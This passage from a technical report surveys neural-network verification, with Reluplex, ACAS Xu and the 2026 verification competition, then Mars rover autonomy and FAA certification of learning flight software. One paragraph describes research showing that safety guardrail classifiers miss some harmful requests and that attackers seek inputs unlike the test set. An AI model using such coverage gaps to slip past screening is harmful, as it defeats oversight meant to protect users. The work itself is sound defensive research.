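These checks could catch many faults, but all except clipping covered only the points engineers examined. Even the separate test data added little coverage. In a sample that Mackall and colleagues print, the training set gives one coefficient as 0.000371 at a sideslip angle of 2 and 0.00093 at an angle of 5. The test set gives 0.00065 at 3.5, the average of the two. The other test values in the sample follow the same pattern, probably because the simulation that supplied them interpolated between entries in a table. Passing this test showed that the network agreed with the interpolated values halfway between table entries.

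Engineers also could not close the gaps between test points by adding more points. Testing ten values for each of five inputs takes 100,000 tests, and testing a hundred values takes ten billion and still leaves gaps. Testing the program code helped even less. A network runs much the same lines of code for every input, so a few runs can cover all the code but show very little about what the network has learned.

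### From test points to guaranteed bounds

In 2001 the engineer Radoslaw Zakrzewski published a way to cover the gaps. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply a function can rise or fall. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K_f$, then

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le K_f\,|x - x'|$$

for every pair of inputs. Suppose that a network $f$ replaces a look-up table $g$, that engineers test both at points a distance $h$ apart, and that the two never differ by more than $E$ at those points. With a single input, every value lies within $h/2$ of a test point, so the difference anywhere is at most

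$$E + (K_f + K_g)\,\frac{h}{2}$$

With $E = 0.005$, $K_f = 2$, $K_g = 1$ and $h = 0.01$, the bound is 0.02. This bound is proven for every input in the range, mostly from ordinary test results. The difficulty is the number of tests. At this spacing, one input that runs from 0 to 1 needs 101 test points, and five such inputs together need about ten billion.

Zakrzewski's patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, applies the method to aircraft fuel gauges. It also covers a network that estimates fuel mass from noisy sensors, if engineers can bound the noise. *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* extends this approach to networks made of polynomials.

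The European record of the patent, *EP 1250648 B1* (2003), dates the first application to December 1999. A better method for verifying a small network that copied a table therefore already existed a year before the Asilomar group settled on statistics and black-box testing as the best methods available.

Later researchers worked on the network's internal structure. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied networks whose units apply a smooth curve to their inputs. They replaced each curve with a chain of boxes that contained it, so that an automatic solver for linear arithmetic could handle the problem. Any property the solver proved using the boxes also held for the real network. If the solver found a violation, they checked it on the real network, and if it did not occur there, they tried again with smaller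 boxes.

The method worked only on very small networks. *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, a 2016 blog post, reports that this was the first relevant paper its writer found in the software-verification literature while looking for research on verifying neural networks. The field was still tiny in 2016, six years after the paper appeared.

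### A network with two units

The main ideas behind later tools fit into a network with one input $x$, between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the specification is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5.

Interval analysis passes ranges of values through the network. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so does $-x$, and each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because it allows both units to reach 1 together, which would require $x$ to be both 1 and −1. De Weerdt, Chu and Mulder (2009), in *Neural Network Output Optimization Using Interval Analysis*, call this the dependency effect and list it, along with the heavy computation, as the method's major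 drawbacks.

Splitting the problem by the sign of $x$ gives a tighter bound:

- if $x \ge 0$, the second unit gives zero and $y = x$, which is at most 1;
- if $x \le 0$, the first unit gives zero and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so $y$ never exceeds 1 and the specification holds.

Each unit can be on or off, so a network with $n$ units has up to $2^n$ patterns. This maximum is 4 for two units, about a million for 20, and about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300. Many patterns are impossible, such as both units being on in the example, and a good tool rules out large groups of them early.

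It can also avoid some splits by using sloping lines as bounds. Between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ never rises above the line $(x+1)/2$, and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ never rises above $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1$$

which proves the specification without any splitting. The $x$ terms cancel because the lines preserve the connection between the units. In a deep network the gaps between the lines and the true outputs add up from layer to layer, so the best current tools use lines first and split where the bounds are too loose.

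The output in this example consists of two straight pieces, so its largest value must occur at the end of a piece, and checking $x = -1$, 0 and 1 is enough to find it. The output of any ReLU network is also made of flat pieces, usually in vast numbers. Such outputs closely resemble the flat-surfaced functions that the Asilomar group had discussed, though this link is an interpretation. Engineers adopted ReLUs because networks that used them trained well, and there is no sign that they had the workshop in mind. Still, small ReLU networks fit the group's forecast.

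### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises an aircraft to carry on, or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which might be too much for certified aircraft computers. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It uses the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds to calculate a score for each of the five pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

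Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out faults in situations they did not cover. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the networks for every input in a given region. They wrote that earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

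Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It first lets some units have outputs that do not match their inputs, then repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times. After it had split about a tenth of the units, the rest often had only one possible state.

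The table shows seven of the ten properties. Each time is the total for all the networks in its row, excluding runs that the researchers stopped for taking too long.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1. If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. In a similar situation, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 |
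| 3. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 |
| 4. The same, in a second set of conditions | 42 | Proved for all | 3 |
| 5. If the other aircraft is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 7. If the aircraft are far apart vertically, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. If they are far apart vertically and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear" | 1 | False | 11 |

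Reluplex proved each of the remaining three properties on one network in 6 to 50 hours. It also solved all eight properties in an easier set, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Five general-purpose solvers were given four hours per property on the same set, and none solved more than three.

The second property turned out to be a mistake in the specification. The tool correctly showed that 35 networks violated it, because they tended to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft was far away. The researchers then learned that this behavior was acceptable. Deciding that the property was wrong was part of validation and required knowledge of the system's purpose, which a faster solver would not have provided.

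Rounding errors could also make the proofs wrong, because Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error regularly and corrected it when it grew too large, but they said this did not strictly guarantee correct answers.

Tools have become far faster since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results on the same networks and ten properties. With the first four properties applied to all 45 networks, there were 186 problems in total, each with a time limit of under two minutes. Three tools solved every problem, including the seventh property. Katz and colleagues had needed an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which they proved the first property. The competition's first 45 problems appear to be that property, and the French tool PyRAT proved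 each of them in under three seconds. PyRAT ran on newer hardware with a graphics processor, but that alone could hardly explain a speedup of several thousand times.

#### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also showed that deciding whether any input within given linear limits makes a ReLU network's output break a given linear condition is NP-complete. The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, because a computer can quickly check a violation given which of the network's units are on and which are off. It is NP-complete because a computer can also quickly translate any problem in NP into this one.

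One set of problems in the 2026 competition did this with logical formulas. Each true-or-false variable became an input between 0 and 1. Half of the network computed the formula, and the other half rejected inputs that were not exactly 0 or 1. The largest formulas in the set had 100 variables and 500 clauses, and each needed 700 hidden units.

NP-completeness therefore means that no method can be fast on every network unless P equals NP, which is still an open question. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-completeness does not prove that the time must double with every added unit, or that any particular network is hard. Four tools solved all 100 of the problems built from formulas.

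### The 2026 competition

The 2026 competition had 13 tools from 11 teams. Eight teams had taken part a year earlier, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94 per cent). A deliberately simple tool, which tried a standard attack and then calculated bounds without splitting the problem into smaller ones, solved 46 per cent.

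A problem counts as solved whether the tool proves that the network has the property or finds a violation. The winner proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a violation in 1,182. The table gives the winner's results on eight of the 24 sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
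| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Image classifiers trained for easier proofs | not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem on VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, but only 62 per cent of those on transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the VGG16 problems let only a few pixels change, which leaves most of the network's units in a fixed state and gives the verifier few cases to check separately. The transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and their designers had already removed the problems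 that a simple method could prove. The classifiers trained for easier proofs were also tested on deliberately difficult cases, so the scores on both sets understate how often the tools succeed.

#### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate gave 955 such answers, at least partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum gave 58, and the winner gave one. These totals combine false proofs with missing or faulty counterexamples, so they do not show how often a tool declared an unsafe network safe.

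A false proof is also the kind of error most likely to go unnoticed. The organisers usually don't know the right answer beforehand. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce it, so a false proof gets full marks when no tool finds the violation. On the small transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties and received the top score for that set, while no other tool proved more than 123. This is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold, because the designers had excluded nearly all the cases with known violations and ACT had given ten wrong answers elsewhere.

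Some of the problem sets address this. The answers to the logical formulas are known in advance, and another set contains hidden violations that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. The winner's one wrong answer was in that set. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it, just as a plan can be checked independently of the planner.

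The need to verify these tools is greater now that AI writes some of them. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It solved 92 per cent of the problems, and the organisers counted none of its answers as wrong. This is impressive evidence from testing, but nobody has verified Vibecheck itself.

### The distance to language models

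The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. *BEAVER* (2025) describes tests on language models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, the largest of which is about 500 times bigger. Language models are transformers, and the largest one tested is about 900,000 times bigger than the vision transformers in the table.

Some researchers have tried to apply the competition's kind of proof to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the model's most likely next word stays the same when the numbers that represent a prompt change very slightly. In one test, with changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of the cases. These certificates are not proofs, because the method multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor that was tuned on examples. The factor was set at 2 after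 1.5 let through some false certificates. The changes are also probably too small to cover replacing even one word of the prompt, in which case they correspond to nothing that a user could type.

A guarantee about prompts would have to cover a far larger set. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which are words or parts of words, so there are about $4 \times 10^{37}$ possible prompts of just eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only submit inputs and read outputs would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A tool that examines the weights does not have to, and proofs about image classifiers already cover far more inputs than anyone could list. But those inputs fill a simple box around one image, and the set of all sensible prompts has no comparably simple shape.

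*BEAVER* makes the problem easier by bounding the probability of a harmful output. Starting from a prompt, it explores possible continuations and adds up their probabilities. Suppose the continuations it has finished include harmful ones with a total probability of 0.02 and harmless ones with a total of 0.90. The remaining 0.08 could be harmful or harmless, so the probability of harm lies between 0.02 and 0.10. The range narrows as the search goes on, and it is valid whenever the user stops. This works for models with 70 billion parameters because the tool runs the model without analysing its weights. The result applies only to the prompts examined, and a different prompt needs a new search. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also limits how often a rare failure occurs instead of proving that it never does.

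These computational limits may well ease. The networks that verifiers could handle grew from about 20 units to 300 by 2017, and by 2026 verifiers could prove some properties of networks with over a hundred million parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, predicts that researchers will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

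### What a faster verifier would still need

For ACAS Xu, engineers could write down what the networks should do in terms of distances, angles and speeds, and they could compare the networks with the original table. Nobody has a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so a verifier has no exact statement to prove about a network that detects pedestrians, and a faster computer does not solve this problem.

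Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take an image that the network classifies correctly and prove that no small change to it alters the answer. For the small transformers in the competition, each of an image's 3,072 colour values could change by at most one step out of 255. That allows roughly $3^{3072}$, or $10^{1465}$, different images, which is too many to test. But they would all look the same to a person, and the proof does not apply to a new photograph of the same object from another angle.

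Accuracy and the share of answers that could be proved were both lower when a network was trained to withstand larger changes. One of the classifiers trained for easier proofs was right on 84 per cent of test images, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it stayed right on 66 per cent when each value changed by up to two steps. For a network of the same design trained to withstand eight steps, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

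Another approach is to specify the scene. In one set of problems, a network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The designers put a second network in front of it, which generates an image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier then has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and engineers can state requirements about position and heading. Nine tools solved all 60 problems. However, the proofs cover only images that the second network can generate. If that network never produces glare on a wet taxiway, the proofs do not apply to glare. Similarly, a proof about a flight controller did not apply to a lag that the designer had left out.

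The same difficulty is more severe for language. The competition's sentence classifiers decide, for example, whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers rewrote each sentence in several ways that kept its meaning, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The property to be verified is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winner showed that this was false for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of those violations may correspond to no sentence, because a box also contains points between and around the sentences that produced it. A proof also does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, or the language model that produces the numbers.

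*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies a similar method to guardrails, the classifiers that screen requests to a language model for harmful content. The researchers drew boxes around known harmful requests and found that the boxes contained points the GPT-2 guardrail would let through, even when they used several smaller boxes instead of one large one. They then fitted a probability distribution to the harmful requests and calculated how much of it each guardrail would catch. At the best threshold for each classifier, GPT-2 would catch 90 per cent, the much larger Llama-3.1-8B 80 per cent, and BERT, an older language model, 55 per cent. The calculation is rigorous for the fitted distribution, but people trying to get past a guardrail will look for requests unlike the ones the researchers collected, and the percentages do not apply to those.

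## Spacecraft autonomy in service since the Remote Agent

Space missions gave AI software control of spacecraft long before anyone could prove much about the software. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) compares the planner now running on the Perseverance rover with four that flew earlier.

| Planner | Spacecraft | Time in use | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | Deep Space One | 48 hours in 1999 | Experiment |
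| CASPER | Earth Observing-1 | Over 12 years, 2003–2017 | Normal operations |
| CASPER | IPEX, a small satellite | 14 months, 2013–2014 | Experiment |
| MEXEC | ASTERIA, a small satellite | 4–20 September 2019 | Experiment |
| Onboard Planner | Perseverance | Since 5 October 2023 | Normal operations |

### A satellite that chose its own pictures

CASPER was part of the Autonomous Sciencecraft, a set of AI programs that JPL and its partners put on the satellite Earth Observing-1. According to *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues, 2005), the software recognised scientifically interesting events, pointed the satellite at them, and sent down only the most valuable data. *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2006) reports that it ran as an experiment from 2003 and became the satellite's main operations system in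 November 2004. The software's event detector was trained on examples, so a learned program helped decide what the satellite photographed.

The designers of the EO-1 science agent built its software in layers, with redundant safeguards to keep a faulty agent from harming the satellite. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes a mainly informal validation. Engineers tested the scenario they expected, then varied its parameters at random, then varied the outcomes of activities as well. JPL later searched the planning model with the Spin model checker, but the search was incomplete.

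These checks were far from a proof, but they supported more than 12 years of service. Earth orbit is fairly predictable, however. Reich and Chien thought that mainly scenario-based tests would not be enough for Perseverance, because Mars is more variable and a rover's activities are harder to predict than a satellite's.

### Choosing rocks for a laser

NASA first delegated small scientific choices to its Mars rovers. *Adaptive sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance rover* (2024) traces this history from the rovers that landed in 2004, which analysed their own images to spot passing dust devils. In 2010 engineers sent the Opportunity rover a program called AEGIS, which chose rocks for its camera to photograph. Scientists specified what the program should look for (Estlin, Nelson and Wiens, 2015).

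Since May 2016, AEGIS has routinely picked targets for ChemCam, an instrument on Curiosity that vaporises a speck of rock with a laser to find out what the rock is made of. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) describes how AEGIS finds rocks in an image, ranks them, chooses among them and immediately points the instrument. *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* (2017) reports that it directed ChemCam 54 times in roughly its first year, after almost every drive when the rover had power to spare. Scientists on Earth still chose most of the targets.

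If AEGIS chooses a poor target, the rover wastes a little energy and one measurement, and scientists can choose another rock the next day. The mission team could therefore accept the software without strong guarantees.

### Driving on Mars

The Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021 with a self-driving program called AutoNav. A bad choice of path could end the mission. People on Earth plan the general route and mark zones the rover must avoid. The rover maps the ground from pairs of images and steers around those zones and any obstacles it detects.

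Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) report in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* that AutoNav evaluated 88 per cent of the 17.7 km that Perseverance drove in its first Martian year. The previous record for such driving was 2.4 km, which Opportunity set over its 14-year life. NASA (2026) reports that on 11 October 2026 Perseverance broke the record for total distance driven on another world.

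The autonomous share of this driving depends on how autonomy is defined. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts it at over 90 per cent of the 42.3 km driven by 11 December 2025. But the paper's breakdown shows that the rover was free to steer around hazards for only 75 per cent of the distance and followed a path sent from Earth for another 23 per cent. The higher figure probably includes stretches where the rover analysed the ground but did not choose the path.

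AutoNav started with cautious limits. It could not drive on slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on a test rover's worst performance in pure sand. For two months in spring 2024, the ground was too steep or too rocky for AutoNav to drive. The team then changed parts of the software and raised some limits, after simulations showed that higher limits would not affect overall performance.

The new software went into use in August 2025, before engineers had finished testing it. The test rover on Earth could not drive for months because engineers had removed motors from it to measure how long the motors would last. The team tested the changes it could not switch off and kept the other new driving features disabled on Mars until it could test them.

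Ordinary fault protection stops the rover when AutoNav's supporting software fails. That software includes visual odometry, which tracks features between images to measure how far the rover has actually moved and whether its wheels are slipping. In late 2024 the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry failed 34 times, and two drives ended in faults. For a third drive, the planners turned off the usual response and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The ground was firm, and the rover was designed to be able to free itself even after 20 metres of wheel motion without progress.

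Another program finds the rover's position on a map made from orbit. The program runs on a commercial processor whose memory has at least 46 unreliable bits, so the rover repeats the calculation. It accepts a position only if two answers agree to within about 10 cm. In February 2026 the first attempt failed a memory check and the next two gave identical answers. Repetition guards against random memory errors, but an error in the program or the map would affect every run the same way.

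Researchers are also trying to add machine learning to AutoNav. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a test rover whose path depends partly on learned hazard ratings. The rover registers a fault if it tries to cross ground with too high a rating. This limit cannot protect the rover from ground that the learned program wrongly rates as safe, so it would still need AutoNav's existing checks on the shape of the terrain.

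### A schedule that changes during the day

Until October 2023, staff on Earth set the time of each of Perseverance's activities in advance, with extra time in case it ran long. When an activity finished early, the rover often sat idle, using energy just to stay awake. Since then, the Onboard Planner has been able to start the next activity sooner or let the rover sleep. It also decides when to run the heaters that warm up motors and instruments before use. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the planner revises the schedule 16 times a day on average. Scientists and engineers still choose the activities.

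The designers kept the planner simple enough to analyse. Once it has placed an activity in the schedule, it does not try a different place for it. The planner can therefore miss a better schedule, but each run takes only about 30 seconds on a very slow computer. The designers also replaced one calculation with a table, which guaranteed that this step would finish. They proved that the whole planner always finishes by showing that every part handles a limited amount of input. The proof does not cover whether the resulting schedule is safe.

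The designers had a method for predicting how long each run would take, which would have let the planner use time more efficiently. They left it out because the gain did not justify the extra software and the work of verifying it.

Testing began in October 2021. Engineers completed 182 test cases, most of them of particular functions such as heating or waking the rover, and opened 59 problem reports. They dropped a planned series of tests under randomly varied conditions because by then they could use plans and data from about 500 Martian days of real operations. Reich and Chien say these tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

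The planner first ran on Mars in three short trials between May and July 2023. More than 150 staff took a training course before it replaced fixed schedules. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports 384 plans over 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025. Reich and Chien had recorded six in-flight anomalies by early 2025, but none made the team go back to fixed schedules. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent.

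*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) explains that staff can predict much of what the planner will do because their tools on Earth use the same core algorithm. This helps them avoid surprises, but it is not an independent check, because a mistake in the algorithm could appear in both the prediction and the schedule.

### Routes planned by a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. Claude examined orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a path with waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions.

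According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's language. AutoNav could still steer the rover around obstacles between waypoints.

Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. This was the same kind of safeguard as a plan validator. The rover's drivers also reviewed the routes. Using ground-level images that Claude had not seen, they could see the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and they divided that part of the route more finely. JPL describes the routes as made without input from human planners, but Anthropic says the drivers made these minor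 changes.

The human review mattered because a simulation can test a route only against the terrain data it contains. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as happened to Spirit in 2009.

The engineers expected Claude to halve the time needed to plan a route. Two successful drives show that the method can work, but are far too few to estimate how often it would fail. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, August 2026) still described the tool as being tested, so it had probably not entered routine use.

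### Whether people on Earth could keep supervising

People on Earth still routinely supervise Perseverance by choosing its activities, setting its limits and reviewing the results. Part of the case for autonomy around 2000 was that such supervision would become infeasible. The radio delay does make it impossible to steer a Mars rover by hand. The 384 plans over 656 Martian days average one every 1.7 Martian days.

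The team that operates the rover's wheels, arm and drill has had up to 60 engineers. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people, more than half of the team, left between September 2024 and December 2025, and that the mission replaced only 40 per cent of them. The rover still drove a record 411.7 metres in one day in June 2025. Autonomy probably helped the smaller team keep going, but the remaining staff also took on extra shifts and postponed other work.

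The team did return to fixed schedules during solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts communication. People can help least during this period, so a planner meant to replace supervision would be most useful then. The rover may have had little to do, but the choice shows that the mission was using its planner mainly to save time and energy rather than to operate without help from Earth.

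The evidence from Mars suggests that the forecast was wrong about day-to-day supervision but right about moment-to-moment control. Mars is a fairly easy test, though, because a rover in trouble can usually stop and wait for instructions.

### What a service record can show

The Onboard Planner ran for 656 Martian days without a problem that forced a return to fixed schedules. As with the Remote Agent's 300 hours of tests, a record without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. After $n$ days without a failure, the limit is about $3/n$ a day, with 95 per cent confidence. For the planner, that is about one such problem every 220 Martian days.

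This is good evidence that the planner is useful, but only a weak guarantee that it won't destroy a rover that cost billions of dollars. Suppose NASA wanted to show from service alone that the chance of such a loss during another ten years of work was no more than one in 1,000. It would need a record 3,000 times as long as those ten years, or 30,000 years, without a loss. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from other evidence, such as tests of the fault protection that should keep a planning mistake from destroying the rover.

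The calculation assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, and visual odometry shows how wrong that assumption can be. Over the mission, visual odometry succeeded 99.83 per cent of the time. The 34 failures on the featureless ground were 42 per cent of the total, which implies about 81 failures in some 48,000 attempts. That works out to one attempt every 0.9 metres, so the rover made about 85 attempts on those 75 metres, and 40 per cent of them failed. At the failure rate elsewhere, about 0.1 per cent, none of those attempts would have been expected to fail.

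Service records also exclude missions that rejected autonomy as too risky. AutoNav's 32 km on Mars likewise exclude terrain that its limits kept it from entering, so that distance is little evidence of how it would have driven there. A record for one version of the software applies only partly to the next, and AutoNav changed in August 2025.

On these missions, people chose the goals or the general route, and the software decided only some of the details. Ordinary fault protection could still stop the spacecraft, and teams gave the software more freedom in stages, after tests or trials. This supports Rushby's forecast that people would accept AI in critical work if they could limit its worst behaviour. But no mission ran the same software without these restraints, so nobody knows how many of its mistakes would otherwise have damaged a spacecraft.

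## Certification rules, and the monitor with a conventional fallback

A NASA team can decide how much risk to take with its own rover, but an aircraft manufacturer has to persuade a regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's approvals show what evidence has been enough to convince someone other than the software's developers.

Jacklin (2008) reported in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that the FAA had not approved any flight controller that learned in the air for use in civil airspace. Ten years later, Nguyen (2018) reported in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* that this was still true of commercial airspace. Neither paper describes an application that the FAA rejected, so few manufacturers may have applied. But Jacklin said there were no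 approvals because nobody had settled how to certify such software. At least for systems that keep learning, this counts against Menzies and Pecheur's claim that enough methods already existed.

The FAA has approved gain scheduling, a more limited kind of adaptation. Engineers choose a finite number of flight conditions, such as combinations of speed and altitude, and design a fixed set of gains for each. The flight computer selects the set for the current conditions. Engineers can test every set before the aircraft enters service, but they can't design and test a set for every kind of damage, because there is no finite list of the ways a wing can break.

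### What the rules assume

The FAA expects developers of flight-critical software to follow DO-178, a set of guidelines from RTCA, a private association of aviation organisations. Version B dates from 1992 and version C from 2011. Developers may propose another method, but as of 2008 nobody had defined one, so developers generally treated the guidelines as requirements.

Under DO-178B, developers write down what the software must do and turn this into detailed requirements. They plan the tests, including the criteria for passing, before they write any code. They must also show which tests check each requirement. The most safety-critical software must meet Level A, the strictest level.

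If an autopilot is required to switch off when the pilot presses a button, a tester knows in advance what should happen. A learning controller is harder to test because its output in the twentieth minute of a flight depends on what it learned in the first nineteen. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a 2016 study that NASA and Honeywell carried out for the FAA, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues point out that the controller's learned values have infinitely many possible combinations. Testers also can't observe the controller's exact state, so they can't easily work out what a test should produce.

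Wilkinson and colleagues trace the conflict to the idea that correct behaviour can be "specified, predicted, and verified prior to operation". Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues had identified almost the same premise in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), a survey for NASA, and saw serious barriers to both adaptive control and AI in civil aviation.

### Jacklin's gaps

Jacklin went through 25 things that DO-178B asks for and judged that learning made six of them harder to provide.

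| What developers must provide | Why learning makes it harder |
|---|---|
| Performance requirements | The usual measures, such as gain and phase margins, assume a controller that stays the same |
| Detailed software requirements | Engineers have only a rough idea of the situations the controller must handle |
| A verification plan | No procedure reliably shows that the controller will learn the right thing in time |
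| Test cases and procedures | Several sets of weights may work, or none, so there may be no single right answer to test for |
| Records of development | Engineers tune the learning by trial and error, and often keep no record of what failed |
| A plan for certification | There is no earlier approval to follow |

Some developers argued that adaptive software could meet every guideline with ordinary methods. Jacklin agreed that they could write all the documents, but DO-178B has no measure of whether a test plan is good enough. The FAA and an engineer acting as its representative judge that, and they had no precedent for learning controllers, so the first applicant would have had the hardest task.

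Jacklin expected simulation to provide much of the evidence, because DO-178B gives credit for realistic simulations. But simulations, like tests of fixed networks, can't cover every combination of conditions. Testing five values for each of 20 parameters would take about 95 trillion runs. Most engineers find Lyapunov proofs hard to follow, and an official who can't follow a proof may give it little weight.

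Duplication, a common safeguard in aviation, also works less well for learning systems. The preferred form under DO-178B is two systems that calculate the same answer in different ways. Two learning controllers may reach the same final state by different routes, so they can disagree along the way without either being faulty.

Jacklin saw two ways to make up for the missing proof of reliability. Engineers could narrow the controller's task until they could specify and test it properly, or they could fly the controller with tools that continuously checked its performance.

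### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

For the most critical functions, regulators often want a failure rate below one in a billion hours. A single aircraft flying day and night would take

$$\frac{10^9 \text{ hours}}{8{,}760 \text{ hours a year}} \approx 114{,}155 \text{ years}$$

to fly a billion hours. Even a billion hours without a failure would not be enough. As with the Onboard Planner's record on Mars, 95 per cent confidence takes about three times as long, or 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

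In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,155 years for the first failure.

They also examined whether engineers could fix bugs as they found them and predict the final version's reliability from the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after one bug was removed to 0.08 per cent after six. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because tests are unlikely to reveal a bug that rarely causes a failure.

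Combining several separately written programs does not avoid the problem, because Butler and Finelli found no adequate basis for assuming that the programs fail independently. If they did, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Demonstrating independence at such low failure rates would again take too much testing.

These calculations assume a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli note that a system whose failure rate changes over time would need even more testing. A learning controller is likely to be such a system, since an hour of flight before it adapts provides little evidence of how reliable it will be afterwards.

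Testing alone can't demonstrate the required reliability for conventional software or for software that learns. DO-178B instead relies on evidence that developers specified, wrote and checked the software carefully. Learning weakens that evidence, and more test flights can't compensate for the loss.

### Rushby on correctness and safety

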